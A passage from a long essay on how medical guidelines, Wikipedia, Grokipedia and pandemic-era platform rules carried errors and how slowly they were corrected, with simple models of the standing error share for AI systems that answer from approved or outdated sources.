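Correction took about 21 years in Britain, counting from 1970. Gilbert and colleagues estimated that a systematic review in 1970 might have prevented over 10,000 infant deaths in the United Kingdom and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia. The estimate assumes that doctors would have acted on a handful of studies and that parents would have followed their advice. It also assumes that someone would have done a systematic review, a method that was rare in medicine then and became common only in the 1990s. The fall in deaths after the campaigns makes the scale of the estimate believable, though 1970 is a generous starting year.

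There is some evidence that the wide adoption of front sleeping made its danger harder to detect. Gilbert and colleagues found that front sleeping looked less dangerous in studies from places where most healthy babies also slept on their fronts. The pooled odds ratio for sudden infant death was about 3 in studies done before the advice changed and about 7 in those done afterwards. When nearly all parents follow the same advice, researchers have few other babies to compare. Hong Kong was a useful comparison because parents there had never adopted front sleeping.

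### Keeping peanuts from young children

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of babies at high risk of allergy to withhold peanuts until the age of three. In 1998 the British government had given similar advice to families with allergies. The reasoning was that an immature immune system might become sensitised to foods introduced too early. No trial had tested whether delay prevented peanut allergy.

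The challenge came from Gideon Lack, an allergist in London. He has said that he asked a room of Israeli doctors how many had recently seen a child with peanut allergy, and was surprised by how few raised their hands. Israeli babies commonly eat Bamba, a peanut snack. In *Early consumption of peanuts in infancy is associated with a low prevalence of peanut allergy* (2008), George Du Toit, Lack and colleagues then compared Jewish schoolchildren in Britain and Israel. The children's similar ancestry made it less likely that genes explained any difference. In Britain, 1.85% of the children had a peanut allergy, compared with 0.17% in Israel. Among babies aged 8 to 14 months, the median intake of peanut protein was 7.1 grams a month in Israel and zero in Britain.

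Britain and Israel differ in many other ways, so the comparison could not prove that eating peanuts protected the children. In 2008 the American academy withdrew its advice to delay peanuts, saying there was no convincing evidence for it. But it did not recommend giving peanuts early, and many parents remained cautious.

The same London group ran LEAP, the trial that settled the question. It enrolled 640 babies with severe eczema, egg allergy or both, and randomly assigned them to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until age five. The results came out in February 2015. Among children who showed no sensitivity to peanut at the start, 13.7% of those assigned to avoid it were allergic by age five, compared with 1.9% of those assigned to eat it. Eating peanut early also helped children who were already mildly sensitive. In January 2017, an expert panel sponsored by the US government recommended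 giving peanut to the highest-risk babies from four to six months, after an allergy test where appropriate.

That was 17 years after the original advice, nine years after the comparison with Israel and just under two years after the trial. Getting good evidence took most of that time, and the guideline panels then moved fairly quickly. In October 2025, David Hill's group in Philadelphia published a study of American medical records, which found that diagnoses of peanut allergy in young children had fallen by more than 40% since before the change. Other things also changed in those years, but a fall is consistent with the trial's results.

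It is harder to establish how much harm the old advice did. Peanut allergy was already rising in the United States before 2000, so the advice cannot have caused the whole increase. It did make its own correction harder in one respect, because British babies ate so little peanut that Lack's group would have learned very little from a comparison within Britain and needed a country where babies ate more of it.

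### Beta-blockers before surgery

Surgery strains the heart, so doctors hoped that beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and lower blood pressure, would protect patients during operations. In 1999 Don Poldermans, a researcher at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam, published the first of a series of trials called DECREASE. That first trial covered 112 high-risk patients having surgery on major blood vessels. Of those given a beta-blocker, 3.4% died of heart causes or had a heart attack within 30 days, compared with 34% of the others.

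POISE, a much larger trial with 8,351 patients, had different results in 2008. A beta-blocker prevented some heart attacks, but 3.1% of the patients who took it died, compared with 2.3% of those on a placebo. Strokes were also twice as common with the beta-blocker, at 1.0% compared with 0.5%. The European Society of Cardiology's 2009 guideline, written by a panel that Poldermans chaired, still recommended beta-blockers before high-risk surgery. Differences in dose and timing were a plausible explanation for the conflicting results. Patients in POISE had started on a high dose a few hours before surgery, while those in DECREASE had started on a low dose at least a week ahead.

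In November 2011, Erasmus dismissed Poldermans for scientific misconduct after its investigators found fabricated or unreliable data in several of his studies. Poldermans said his errors were unintentional. The investigators reached no verdict on the 1999 trial, and the European guideline stayed in force.

Sonia Bouri, Matthew Shun-Shin and colleagues at Imperial College London then recalculated the evidence without the DECREASE trials. *Meta-analysis of secure randomised controlled trials of β-blockade to prevent perioperative death in non-cardiac surgery* (2013) pooled the nine remaining trials and found that starting a beta-blocker before surgery increased deaths by 27% (confidence interval 1% to 60%). POISE supplied most of the data, so the objection about its dose applies to this result too. The European society announced a review soon afterwards. Its new guideline, published in August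 2014, downgraded the advice, so that doctors "may consider" starting the drug in certain patients.

The change came six years after POISE, more than two and a half years after the dismissal and one year after the Imperial analysis. The delay after the dismissal is the hardest to defend, because the society didn't need new research to warn readers that its advice depended partly on trials under investigation. The society now offers a chat tool that, according to ESC's *Guidelines and Scientific Documents*, answers only from its current guidelines. In 2012 a tool like that would have repeated the 2009 advice, which was still current.

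The number of people who died as a result is disputed. In January 2014 Graham Cole and Darrel Francis, two of the Imperial researchers, published an estimate of up to 800,000 deaths in Europe over five years in the *European Heart Journal*, which soon took the article down. The estimate depended on the 27% figure and on how many surgical patients had started the drug because of the guideline, which nobody had measured well. Given the uncertainty in the 27% alone, the total could be anywhere from a few tens of thousands to more than a million. The advice probably caused deaths, but any estimate of how many is close to a guess.

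Unreliable trials affect many other guidelines. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) started with 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included results from them. They then repeated 3,902 of the reviews' pooled calculations without the retracted trials. The effect changed direction in 8.4% of the calculations and gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%. The reviews whose conclusions changed most had supplied evidence to 157 guideline documents.

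Not all of those guidelines are wrong. One of them, on nausea after surgery, drew on a review in which removing the retracted trials reversed the comparison between two drugs, but its panel had not used that comparison. The study shows more clearly that the warnings don't reach the people who need them. Journals took a median of 21 months to retract a trial, and 38% of the reviews came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted. Checking for retraction notices would not have revealed the problem with DECREASE in time either, because the 1999 trial had still not been retracted when the European guideline changed.

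### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Doctors have also given beta-blockers to most heart attack survivors for decades, because trials up to the 1980s showed that the drugs saved lives. Hospitals now reopen blocked arteries within hours and prescribe statins, so many survivors have little lasting damage. The old trials, even if sound, could therefore be a poor guide to treating today's patients. A common measure of damage is the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and a value of 50% or more counts as preserved.

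The new trials had mixed results. In 2024 the Swedish-led REDUCE-AMI trial found no benefit from beta-blockers among 5,020 patients with a preserved ejection fraction. Over about three and a half years, 7.9% of those assigned to a beta-blocker died or had another heart attack, compared with 8.3% of the others. REBOOT, a trial of 8,505 patients in Spain and Italy published in August 2025, also found no benefit. But results published at the same time from 5,574 patients in Norway and Denmark favoured the drugs. There, 14.2% of the patients on beta-blockers died or had a new heart attack or another serious heart or circulation problem, compared with 16.3% of the others. The difference was mainly due to fewer heart attacks.

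Part of the disagreement comes from which patients the trials enrolled. REBOOT and the Nordic trials also included patients with an ejection fraction between 40% and 49%. When researchers pooled the patients in that range, beta-blockers reduced deaths, heart attacks and heart failure by about a quarter. Another analysis, from November 2025, pooled 17,801 patients with an ejection fraction of at least 50% and found almost no difference, 8.1% against 8.3%.

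The French ABYSS trial (2024) tested whether patients who had been on beta-blockers for some time could safely stop. Half of the 3,698 patients were assigned to stop. The trial could not show that stopping was safe, because 23.8% of those who stopped died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were admitted to hospital for heart trouble, compared with 21.1% of those who continued. Most of the difference was in hospital admissions. A patient who has just had a heart attack may therefore need different advice from one who has taken the pills for three years.

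In February 2025 the American guideline on heart attacks still recommended starting a beta-blocker within 24 hours in almost everyone who could safely take one. That advice now seems to need revision for patients with a preserved ejection fraction. It is hard to name the year it became wrong, because the benefit probably shrank gradually as other treatments improved, and nobody ran a large trial to check until long afterwards.

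### The standing error share

A simple model shows how error rates and correction lags combine. Suppose that correct statements in a reference become wrong at a rate *h* per year, and that each stays wrong for an average of *L* years, counted from the moment it becomes wrong. Let *w* be the share of statements that are wrong at a given moment. New errors can only come from the correct statements, so they arrive at a rate of *h*(1 − *w*). Corrections remove errors at a rate of *w*/*L*. The share stops changing when the two rates are equal:

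h(1 − w) = w/L, which gives w = hL/(1 + hL)

With *h* = 5% and *L* = 3 years, *hL* is 0.15 and the standing error share is 0.15/1.15, or 13%. If an AI system answers from a copy of the reference that is a year behind, each error lasts four years in the copy, and the share rises to 0.20/1.20, or about 17%. The year's delay increases the number of wrong statements by more than a quarter, even if the language model reads the text perfectly and though the publisher has made no additional mistakes.

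These inputs are illustrative, and the studies don't establish a precise value for *h*. The Spanish figures imply that about 6% of recommendations a year come to need an update, which is close to the 5% used here. But only one of the 113 changed direction, or roughly 0.25% a year. At that rate, with the same three-year lag, the standing error share is below 1%. The heart guidelines fall in between, with downgrades and reversals amounting to 1.6% a year if the versions that Neuman and colleagues compared were about six years apart. The error share therefore depends heavily on whether "wrong" includes advice that is slightly too confident or only advice that points the wrong way.

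All of these rates leave out errors that nobody has exposed. If the advice on peanuts had existed in 1980, a literature review that year would probably have passed it, because no trial contradicted it. In the model, statements also start out correct, but the advice on front sleeping was wrong when it was first printed. Such errors add to the standing share without affecting *h*. They also complicate the effect of a slow copy, because a system that is a year behind will pick up a new error a year late.

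The evidence on *L* is no firmer. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* covers 22 new cancer treatments that German guidelines added between 2022 and 2024. On average, a treatment was added 1.7 years after the late-stage trial supporting it was published, or three years when there was only an earlier-stage trial. Panels may be slower to remove something that doctors already use. An older analysis, discussed in *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, found that important research results took an average of 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks, and another 9.3 years to reach half of the patients they applied to.

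The formula uses the mean lag, so a few very long-lived errors can strongly affect the result. If 95 out of 100 errors in a reference last two years and the other five last 22, roughly as long as the advice on front sleeping continued after there was evidence against it, the mean is three years, even though a typical error lasts two.

### Living guidelines

The main reply is that guidelines no longer have to wait for a five-year revision. The panel behind a "living" guideline searches continually for new evidence and changes individual recommendations as soon as it needs to. This approach spread during the Covid-19 pandemic, and there is good evidence that it can be fast.

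McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, studied 26 living guidelines from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England. NICE staff searched for new evidence every week and checked ongoing trials every month. They published updates an average of 29 days after finding a reason for change. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before NICE updated or withdrew it, and the median for those on drugs was 335 days. An earlier analysis had put the median life of a whole NICE guideline at 60 months.

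Covid-19 was an unusual test, backed by a great deal of money and attention. More than 90% of the 1,182 recommendations rested on committee consensus, and over half were about organising services. Updates based on quantitative studies took longer, 38 days on average. Australia's living guideline on stroke is a more ordinary case, and it is slower. The median time from starting a change to submitting it for government approval is about six months, which is still much less than five years.

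Staffing is the main constraint. *Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?*, an evaluation of the Australian project, found the approach feasible even for a large guideline and saw signs that it increased trust. But the workload was heavy and unpredictable, and volunteers did much of the work. The evaluation recommended reserving the method for diseases that affect many people and have fast-moving research. In the Spanish study, 43 people spent 1,171 hours checking the recommendations once. They retrieved 39,136 references, 69 of which could trigger an update.

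Some groups that want a living guideline can't afford one. The panel that produced Australia and New Zealand's 2023 guideline on high blood pressure in pregnancy expected parts of it to need revision within two years. According to *Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension*, the panel lacked sustained funding for the software and specialists. A living guideline might cost less in a field where research moves slowly. The panel behind a European and North American guideline on constipation in children argued that a living version would suit its subject because few new trials appear each year, though the societies would still have to find the resources.

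When guidelines are updated faster, an AI system also loses more by using an old copy. If NICE's 29 days were the whole lag and *h* were 5%, only about 0.4% of statements would be wrong at any moment. In an AI system whose copy was a year behind, about 5% would be wrong, and users would lose most of the benefit of the weekly searches.

Living methods would have helped in some of these cases more than in others. Continual reviews from 1970 could have picked up the studies on front sleeping, which were already in print. But there was no peanut trial to find until Lack's group published theirs in 2015. In the DECREASE case, a living guideline might have recommended beta-blockers even sooner, because the early trials looked excellent. Correcting it would then have required someone outside the panel to show that the data were unreliable, and the panel to act on that finding.

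## Encyclopedias and the rule of following approved sources

Clinical guideline panels judge the evidence themselves, whereas encyclopedia writers mostly summarise what others have published. Wikipedia's rules stop its volunteer writers from doing much else, so they work under nearly the same instruction as a grounded AI system. Wikipedia also keeps a public record of almost every change, so its errors are easier to date than most.

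### Nature's comparison with Britannica

In December 2005 the journal Nature published a comparison of Wikipedia and the online Encyclopaedia Britannica. Its news staff chose 50 scientific subjects in advance, took material on each from both websites and sent each pair to an expert without revealing which text came from which site. The experts looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements. They returned 42 usable reviews, and the staff counted the problems they reported.

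The reviewers found 162 problems in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per Wikipedia article and three per Britannica article. They also found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misinterpretations of important concepts. The two entries on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev together had the most errors, with 19 in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica.

Three months later, Encyclopædia Britannica demanded a retraction in *Fatally Flawed* (2006), objecting that Nature had described Wikipedia as coming "close" when Wikipedia had a third more errors. *Fatally Flawed* also criticized the choice of material. One reviewer had judged Britannica's coverage of lipids from the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article. Others had received yearbook pieces or text from an encyclopedia for students. The entry on the aldol reaction, a topic in organic chemistry, combined parts of two articles.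 Nature had not checked its reviewers' claims, and Britannica considered dozens of them mistaken or matters of opinion.

Nature (2006) refused to retract. It replied that it had compared what users would find on the two websites, that it had taken excerpts from both, and that Britannica disputed fewer than half of the 123 points. In a longer response, it conceded that the spliced aldol text might have confused the reviewer. Its main defence was that the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia they were reading, so their honest mistakes would have raised both error counts equally.

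That argument holds for the difference between the counts but not for their ratio. If 40 items on each list were reviewers' mistakes, the true counts would be 122 and 83, and Wikipedia would have 47% more errors instead of 32%. The comparison is good evidence that both encyclopedias contained many errors, but weaker evidence of how close they were in accuracy. Some of the facts were also hard to settle. Britannica had called Mendeleev the 17th child in his family, and the reviewer, a historian who had written a book about him, said he was the 13th. Britannica answered that he may have been the 13th or the 14th.

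### Correction by edition and by open editing

For most of Britannica's history, a correction reached readers only when they consulted a newer printing. The physicist Harvey Einbinder complained in *The Myth of the Britannica* (1964) that the printings of his day still carried many articles from decades-old editions. By 2005 the company could change its website at any time, but each correction still had to wait for staff to make it. *Britannica responds to Nature* (2006), in the Signpost, a newsletter written by Wikipedia editors, reported that a Britannica spokesman admitted the company had already known about some of the errors and had not yet fixed them.

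Wikipedia's volunteers started a correction project on 22 December, the day Nature released its list, and reported 34 days later that they had fixed everything on it. By the time Britannica replied in March, it had corrected the errors it accepted. Both corrected their mistakes fairly quickly once an outsider had found them.

Open editing lets any reader correct an error without waiting for the staff, but other editors can undo the correction just as easily. One caller to the NPR radio programme *Truth And The World Of Wikipedia Gatekeepers* (2012) corrected a mix-up between two television cowboys in less than a week. Another caller, a geologist, needed about six attempts over a month to fix an entry on rock formations in Montana, although he cited the state's geological survey.

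### What Wikipedia's rules require

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, a statement must have appeared in a reliable published source before an editor can add it, even if the editor is sure it is true. Wikipedia's "no original research" policy bars editors from adding their own analysis. They are supposed to rely mainly on secondary sources, such as works by historians. They may use primary sources, including trial records, only for plain facts that any educated person could confirm.

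Wikipedia's rule on due weight, part of its neutrality policy, requires editors to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of the site, wrote that the view of an extremely small minority doesn't belong in Wikipedia, "whether it's true or not, whether you can prove it, or not", except perhaps in a side article.

Suppose an editor finds a document proving that the textbooks are wrong about something. She can't add her conclusion, because nobody has published it. If she cites the document, other editors can object that she is interpreting a primary source. If she publishes her argument in a journal, the encyclopedia may mention it, but only as a minority view until other authors agree with her. A claim that contradicts the prevailing view in its field also needs several high-quality sources. At each stage, other editors can cite a rule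 when they restore the textbooks' error.

The verifiability policy used to include the phrase "verifiability, not truth", which is similar to the distinction between groundedness and accuracy. Not all editors like the idea, and the Wikipedia essay *Verifiability, and truth*, which is not official policy, argues that articles must also conform to known facts. The official rules partly allow for this, because editors can agree to omit a statement even if a source supports it. When reliable sources disagree, editors are supposed to describe the disagreement.

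### The Haymarket trial

On 4 May 1886 someone threw a bomb at police who were breaking up a workers' rally near Haymarket Square in Chicago. Seven policemen and at least four civilians died in the explosion and the gunfire that followed. A jury convicted eight anarchists, and the state hanged four of them. Historians have long regarded the trial as a miscarriage of justice. Wikipedia's article went further and stated that the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting any of the defendants with the bombing.

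Timothy Messer-Kruse, a labour historian at Bowling Green State University in Ohio, had seen the same claim in a textbook. One of his students asked what the court had talked about for six weeks if there was no evidence. He checked the trial records and found that the jury had heard 118 witnesses. In On the Media's *Professor Versus Wikipedia*, he described testimony about secret meetings to plan the bombing and about a defendant who had assembled bombs on the day of the attack. The prosecution had also presented chemical evidence, some of the first in an American trial.

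Messer-Kruse first tried to correct the article in 2009, according to Bowling Green State University's *Wikipedia experience sparks national debate* (2012). Another editor reversed his change within about five minutes. Skomorokh (2012), in *Scholars and spin doctors contend with the emergent wikiorder*, recounts the reasons editors gave him over the next two years. They first objected that his changes had no source, then that he relied on primary documents. After his book on the trial came out in 2011, they objected that he was giving undue weight to a minority view. One editor told him that if all historians but one said the sky was green in 1888, Wikipedia would have to report that most historians said it was green. He tried again, received a warning about possible vandalism and gave up.

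In February 2012 he described the dispute in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*. The article brought public attention but no new evidence, and within days editors made most of the changes he had wanted. This was more than two years after he first tried to make them and about nine years after he began publishing on the subject.

Some editors thought he had given up too easily. One pointed out that he had made only about a dozen edits in each of the two years and had cited a blog. Another had trouble matching his account to the site's log. Historians also disputed his wider argument that the trial was fair by the standards of its time. LAWCHA's *Haymarket on Trial* (2012), a post by an association of labour historians, described his book as an attempt to convict the anarchists again. A commenter on the post criticised his use of a police captain's memoir that the city's police superintendent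 had called a fabrication.

Those objections concern whether the defendants were guilty and whether the trial was fair. Whether the prosecution offered any evidence is a much simpler question, which anyone could answer by opening the transcript online. Even the policy on primary sources, at least as it now stands, allows plain facts of that kind. The editors treated a sentence they could have checked in minutes as a contested interpretation. The article now describes the evidence that one defendant may have built the bomb, and attributes to Messer-Kruse the argument that the trial was fair.

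### Why volunteers defer to sources

The best defence of the rule is that volunteers cannot judge every specialist claim and most people who want to overturn an established account are wrong. Andrew Lih, who wrote a history of Wikipedia, told NPR that its editors are not experts and should not pretend they can assess historical documents. Phoebe Ayers, a trustee of the foundation that runs the site, told On the Media that Wikipedia's editors should not decide which historical theories are valid.

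A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that volunteers judged every challenge to a sourced statement on its merits. Let *p* be the share of challenges that are right, and *q* the chance that a volunteer judges a challenge correctly. Out of all challenges, volunteers would accept a share *pq* that are right and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) that are wrong. The good changes outnumber the bad ones only if

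p + q > 1

If 5% of challenges are right, refusing every one is the correct decision 95% of the time, so volunteers who judge each challenge must be right more than 95% of the time to do better. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and nobody seems to have measured what share of challenges on Wikipedia are right. But a site anyone can edit attracts cranks, pranksters and publicists, so a low share is plausible.

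The same condition shows where the defence is weak. Volunteers can't reliably work out who built a bomb in 1886, but *q* is close to 1 when they only have to check whether any witnesses testified. A rule that treats both questions alike spares volunteers the difficult judgements, but it also stops them from correcting errors they could easily check.

A conventional encyclopedia gets a higher *q* by choosing its judges. Messer-Kruse told NPR that he had written several commissioned encyclopedia articles that drew on his research, so some supposedly slower reference works may have been ahead of Wikipedia on this subject.

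### How quickly planted errors disappear

Researchers have tested how quickly Wikipedia corrects errors by inserting false statements. In an early experiment, the communications scholar Alexander Halavais planted 13, and editors deleted all of them in less than three hours, according to a *Chronicle* article quoted by Jerz, who teaches writing. But Halavais had made all the changes from one account, so an editor who found one could look up the rest.

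The philosopher P.D. Magnus tried to avoid this problem in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008). He added 36 invented claims to articles about dead philosophers and made the claims harder to connect with one another. Editors removed or questioned between a third and a half of them within 48 hours, and Magnus then removed the rest himself. His experiment therefore covered only the first two days, and some of the surviving claims might have lasted much longer.

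In *Disinformation on the Web* (2016), Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec studied more than 20,000 hoax articles, each about something that did not exist. Editors flagged about 90% of them within an hour, but about 1% survived for more than a year. That 1% alone brings the average lifetime to more than three and a half days, although the typical hoax lasted less than an hour. An article on Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal god, survived for nearly ten years, until 2015, and the name got into a book on religion. Hoaxes probably last longer than the study's figures suggest, because it could count only those that somebody had caught.

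In a further test, people who saw a hoax article beside a genuine one picked out the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A computer program that also used information such as the author's editing history and links from other articles got 86% right. The better hoaxes looked like ordinary articles, so careful reading was not enough to identify them.

All of these studies involved new falsehoods that had no good source, which Wikipedia's volunteers look for when they patrol recent changes. The sentence about the Haymarket trial was different because it had been in the article for some time and agreed with textbooks. Planted errors often disappear within hours, but the patrols do little about an error that the sources share. Such an error can last for years, and the patrols may protect it by reversing people who try to remove it.

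### Circular citation

Sometimes an error starts in the encyclopedia and a published source repeats it later. Eric Randall described a well-documented case in *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (*The New Yorker*, 2014). In July 2008 Dylan Breves, an American student, edited the article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon. As a joke, he added that people also called it the Brazilian aardvark. He had made up the name and gave no source.

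Nobody removed the claim, and other websites copied it. The name then appeared in British newspapers and in a book from a university press. Eventually a Wikipedia editor looking for a source cited a 2010 article in *The Telegraph*. The claim now met the formal test of verifiability because a national newspaper supported it. If Breves had tried to remove it, editors could have told him that his own memory was not a published source.

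The name "Brazilian aardvark" stayed in the article for about six years, until Randall's account gave editors a published reason to reject it. By then the article had led some people to use the name, so the false statement had become partly true.

Wikipedia's policy forbids citing publications that rely on Wikipedia, but the rule is hard to apply because newspapers rarely say where they looked up a minor fact. Counting sources doesn't solve the problem, because five newspapers may all have copied the same sentence.

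### From the Daily Mail to the perennial sources list

In February 2017, after about a month of discussion, editors of the English Wikipedia decided to stop using the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, as a source in most cases. They cited its reputation for poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication. The newspaper replied that in 2014 it had barred its journalists from using Wikipedia as their only source.

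Editors made similar decisions about other outlets, and since 2018 they have collected these decisions in the perennial sources list. The list sorts repeatedly discussed outlets into categories from generally reliable to blacklisted, and Wikipedia's software blocks new links to blacklisted sites. It is much looser than a typical grounded system's approved list, because editors can also cite outlets that aren't on it. According to *What did Elon change?* (2025), an analysis of Wikipedia and a new rival, 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations go to sources rated generally reliable, 2.9% to generally unreliable ones and 0.04% to blacklisted ones. The remaining citations, more than four in five, go to sources with some other rating or none.

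In September 2025, Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Wales and left in 2002, called for an end to "source blacklists", the third of his proposals for reform in Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses*. He argues that the list is ideologically one-sided and that editors treat it as strict policy although it has no official status. He wants articles to cite disfavoured outlets when relevant and to explain how different groups regard them. In a related essay, he attacks the neutrality policy's warnings against "false balance", which he sees as a way of taking sides.

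Defenders of the list reply that it records the results of open discussions, which anyone can reopen, and that outlets earn their ratings through past accuracy. Wales has defended giving a leading medical journal more weight than a crank.

Rating a whole outlet saves editors from having the same argument about every article it publishes, but they also lose its accurate reports. If a poorly rated outlet is the first to expose an error, the correction may have to wait until a better-rated one repeats the story. But the list was not the deciding factor in either of the cases above. Messer-Kruse had a book from an academic publisher, and editors turned him down because of due weight. The citation for the Brazilian aardvark came from a newspaper that editors generally consider reliable. Sanger's complaint about false balance is more relevant to the Haymarket problem, although a looser rule on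 balance would admit many bad challenges as well as good ones.

### Grokipedia

On 27 October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model, Grok. It opened with about 885,000 articles, many of them adapted from Wikipedia. Musk presented it as a corrective to Wikipedia's political bias.

*What did Elon change?* used Wikipedia's own list to compare the sources of the two encyclopedias:

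| Rating on Wikipedia's list | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Blacklisted sources are a tiny share of citations in both Grokipedia and Wikipedia, but 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cite at least one, about nine times the proportion on Wikipedia. These figures include the articles Grokipedia adapted from Wikipedia, so the difference is probably larger for the articles Grok wrote from scratch.

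The analysis also found that Grokipedia cites sources that rank very low on broader measures of quality, which do not come from Wikipedia's editors. This matters because someone who agrees with Sanger could object to faulting Grokipedia for ignoring a list that it was meant to escape. In *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), Aliakbar Mehdizadeh and Martin Hilbert did not use the list. They sorted the sources of 72 matched pairs of articles by type and found that Grokipedia relied less than Wikipedia on academic work and more on user-generated content and civic organisations. Taha Yasseri and Saeedeh Mohammadi, in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025), found that Grokipedia's articles were typically longer than Wikipedia's, with fewer references per word. None of these studies directly measured how many statements were false.

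Readers cannot edit Grokipedia directly. At launch they could only report errors, but since November 2025 they have been able to propose changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. *The Verge* reported in December 2025 that Grok's decisions were inconsistent and that the public log made it hard to see what had changed. On Wikipedia, Messer-Kruse could at least see which editors had opposed him and read their reasons, and others could later examine the whole dispute.

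A model could in principle be a better judge than Wikipedia's volunteers, because it can read a long trial transcript in seconds and has no article of its own to defend. It might have accepted Messer-Kruse's correction on the first day. But the condition *p* + *q* > 1 also applies to Grok, and a model that accepts good corrections quickly can accept bad ones just as quickly. Without a measured value of *q*, we can tell little from the number of changes it accepts about whether the encyclopedia is improving.

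Other AI systems already use Grokipedia as a source. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that ChatGPT had cited it in answers to questions about Iranian institutions and a British historian. If a website copies such an answer and Grok later retrieves that page, Grokipedia can cite its own claim, as Wikipedia did with the Brazilian aardvark.

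## Official positions enforced by online platforms during the pandemic

Wikipedia's editors decide for themselves which sources to trust, but during the Covid-19 pandemic the largest online platforms left much of that decision to health authorities. YouTube deleted videos that contradicted official medical advice, and Facebook deleted posts that made any claim on a list it compiled after consulting health organisations. These policies are the closest large precedent for limiting public answers to official sources, although the platforms were policing other people's posts rather than writing their own answers.

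### Deletion, ranking and labels

Critics and defenders of these policies often fail to distinguish between deleting a post, ranking it lower, and attaching a label that gives the official view. Fewer people come across a post that is ranked lower, although anyone with the link can still open it. Someone trying to correct an official error may still reach a reader who can confirm the correction if the post is labelled, but not if it is deleted.

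Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of Facebook's content rules, explained the company's approach in April 2020 in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020). Facebook deleted claims that could lead to "imminent physical harm", such as the claim that drinking bleach cures the virus. It left other claims for more than 60 outside fact-checking organisations to check. When a fact-checker rated a post false, Facebook ranked it lower, put a warning on it and used software to find copies.

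In March 2020 Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts based on about 4,000 fact-checking articles, or roughly 10,000 posts per article. A single mistaken article could therefore lead to mistaken warnings on thousands of posts. Rosen also reported that 95% of the time, people who saw a warning did not go on to view the post. He did not say how many people would have opened the same posts without a warning, so the figure does not show that warnings were almost as effective as deletion.

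YouTube had a similar middle category. According to an archived copy of its *Our commitments*, YouTube deleted videos that broke its rules and reduced the spread of "borderline" videos that came close to breaking them.

### What the rules banned, and when

In April 2020 Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, told CNN that "anything that would go against World Health Organization recommendations" would violate the platform's policy, according to Gigafact. A YouTube spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, that the ban covered claims about the treatment, prevention, diagnosis and transmission of the virus, and that the company enforced it according to "evolving guidance". In October 2020 YouTube extended the ban to claims about Covid-19 vaccines, such as that they cause infertility or contain microchips, according to a Reuters report republished by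 the World Economic Forum (2020).

Facebook kept a list of specific claims that it banned. MPR News' *Facebook bans debunked claims about COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) reported that the company added false claims about Covid-19 vaccines to the list in December 2020. On 8 February 2021 it added several more, including that vaccines cause autism, that catching the disease is safer than getting the vaccine, and that the virus is man-made.

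Any error in the guidance of the World Health Organization (WHO) immediately became an error in YouTube's rule, whereas an error reached Facebook's list only if its staff decided to add the claim. In principle, YouTube's rule also corrected itself when WHO did, but a version of YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* from after the pandemic's peak warned users that policy changes might lag behind new guidance.

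YouTube later narrowed its rules. The Post Millennial, another conservative outlet, compared an archived version with a newer one and found that YouTube had deleted the section on social distancing. The older version also banned the claim that Covid-19 vaccines do not reduce the risk of catching the disease, but the newer one banned only the claim that they do not reduce the risk of serious illness or death. The original wording had become hard to defend because protection against infection had turned out to be partial and to fade within months.

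In 2023 YouTube ended several of its Covid-19 policies and moved the rest into a broader policy on medical misinformation. It retired the remaining standalone rules in December 2024, according to a letter that its parent company, Alphabet, sent to Congress in September 2025. Alphabet also promised a chance to return to creators whose channels YouTube had terminated under rules no longer in force. YouTube's current *Medical misinformation policy* still bans claims about how diseases spread if they contradict local health authorities, though it no longer mentions WHO.

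Meta, Facebook's parent company, dropped its Covid-19 rules in June 2023 in countries that no longer had a declared emergency. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, along with the warnings and lower rankings based on those fact-checkers' ratings.

### "COVID-19 is NOT airborne"

The best test of such rules is a case in which the authority was wrong. Early in the pandemic, WHO held that the virus spread mainly through coughs, sneezes and speech, in droplets that fall to the ground within about a metre. People could then protect themselves by keeping their distance and washing their hands. But if the virus also floated in much smaller particles, called aerosols, people could catch it across a room, and ventilation and good masks mattered far more.

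On 11 February 2020 WHO's director-general told a press conference that the virus was airborne, then apologised for using a "military word" and said he had meant droplets. According to *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, a study of infection-control science during the pandemic, WHO wanted to discourage what it saw as excessive caution at a time when protective equipment was scarce worldwide and health officials in newly affected countries were inspecting outbreaks in hazmat suits. On 28 March WHO posted a "fact check" on social media, *COVID-19 is NOT airborne*, in which it said the droplets were "too heavy to hang in the air" and asked readers to help stop misinformation.

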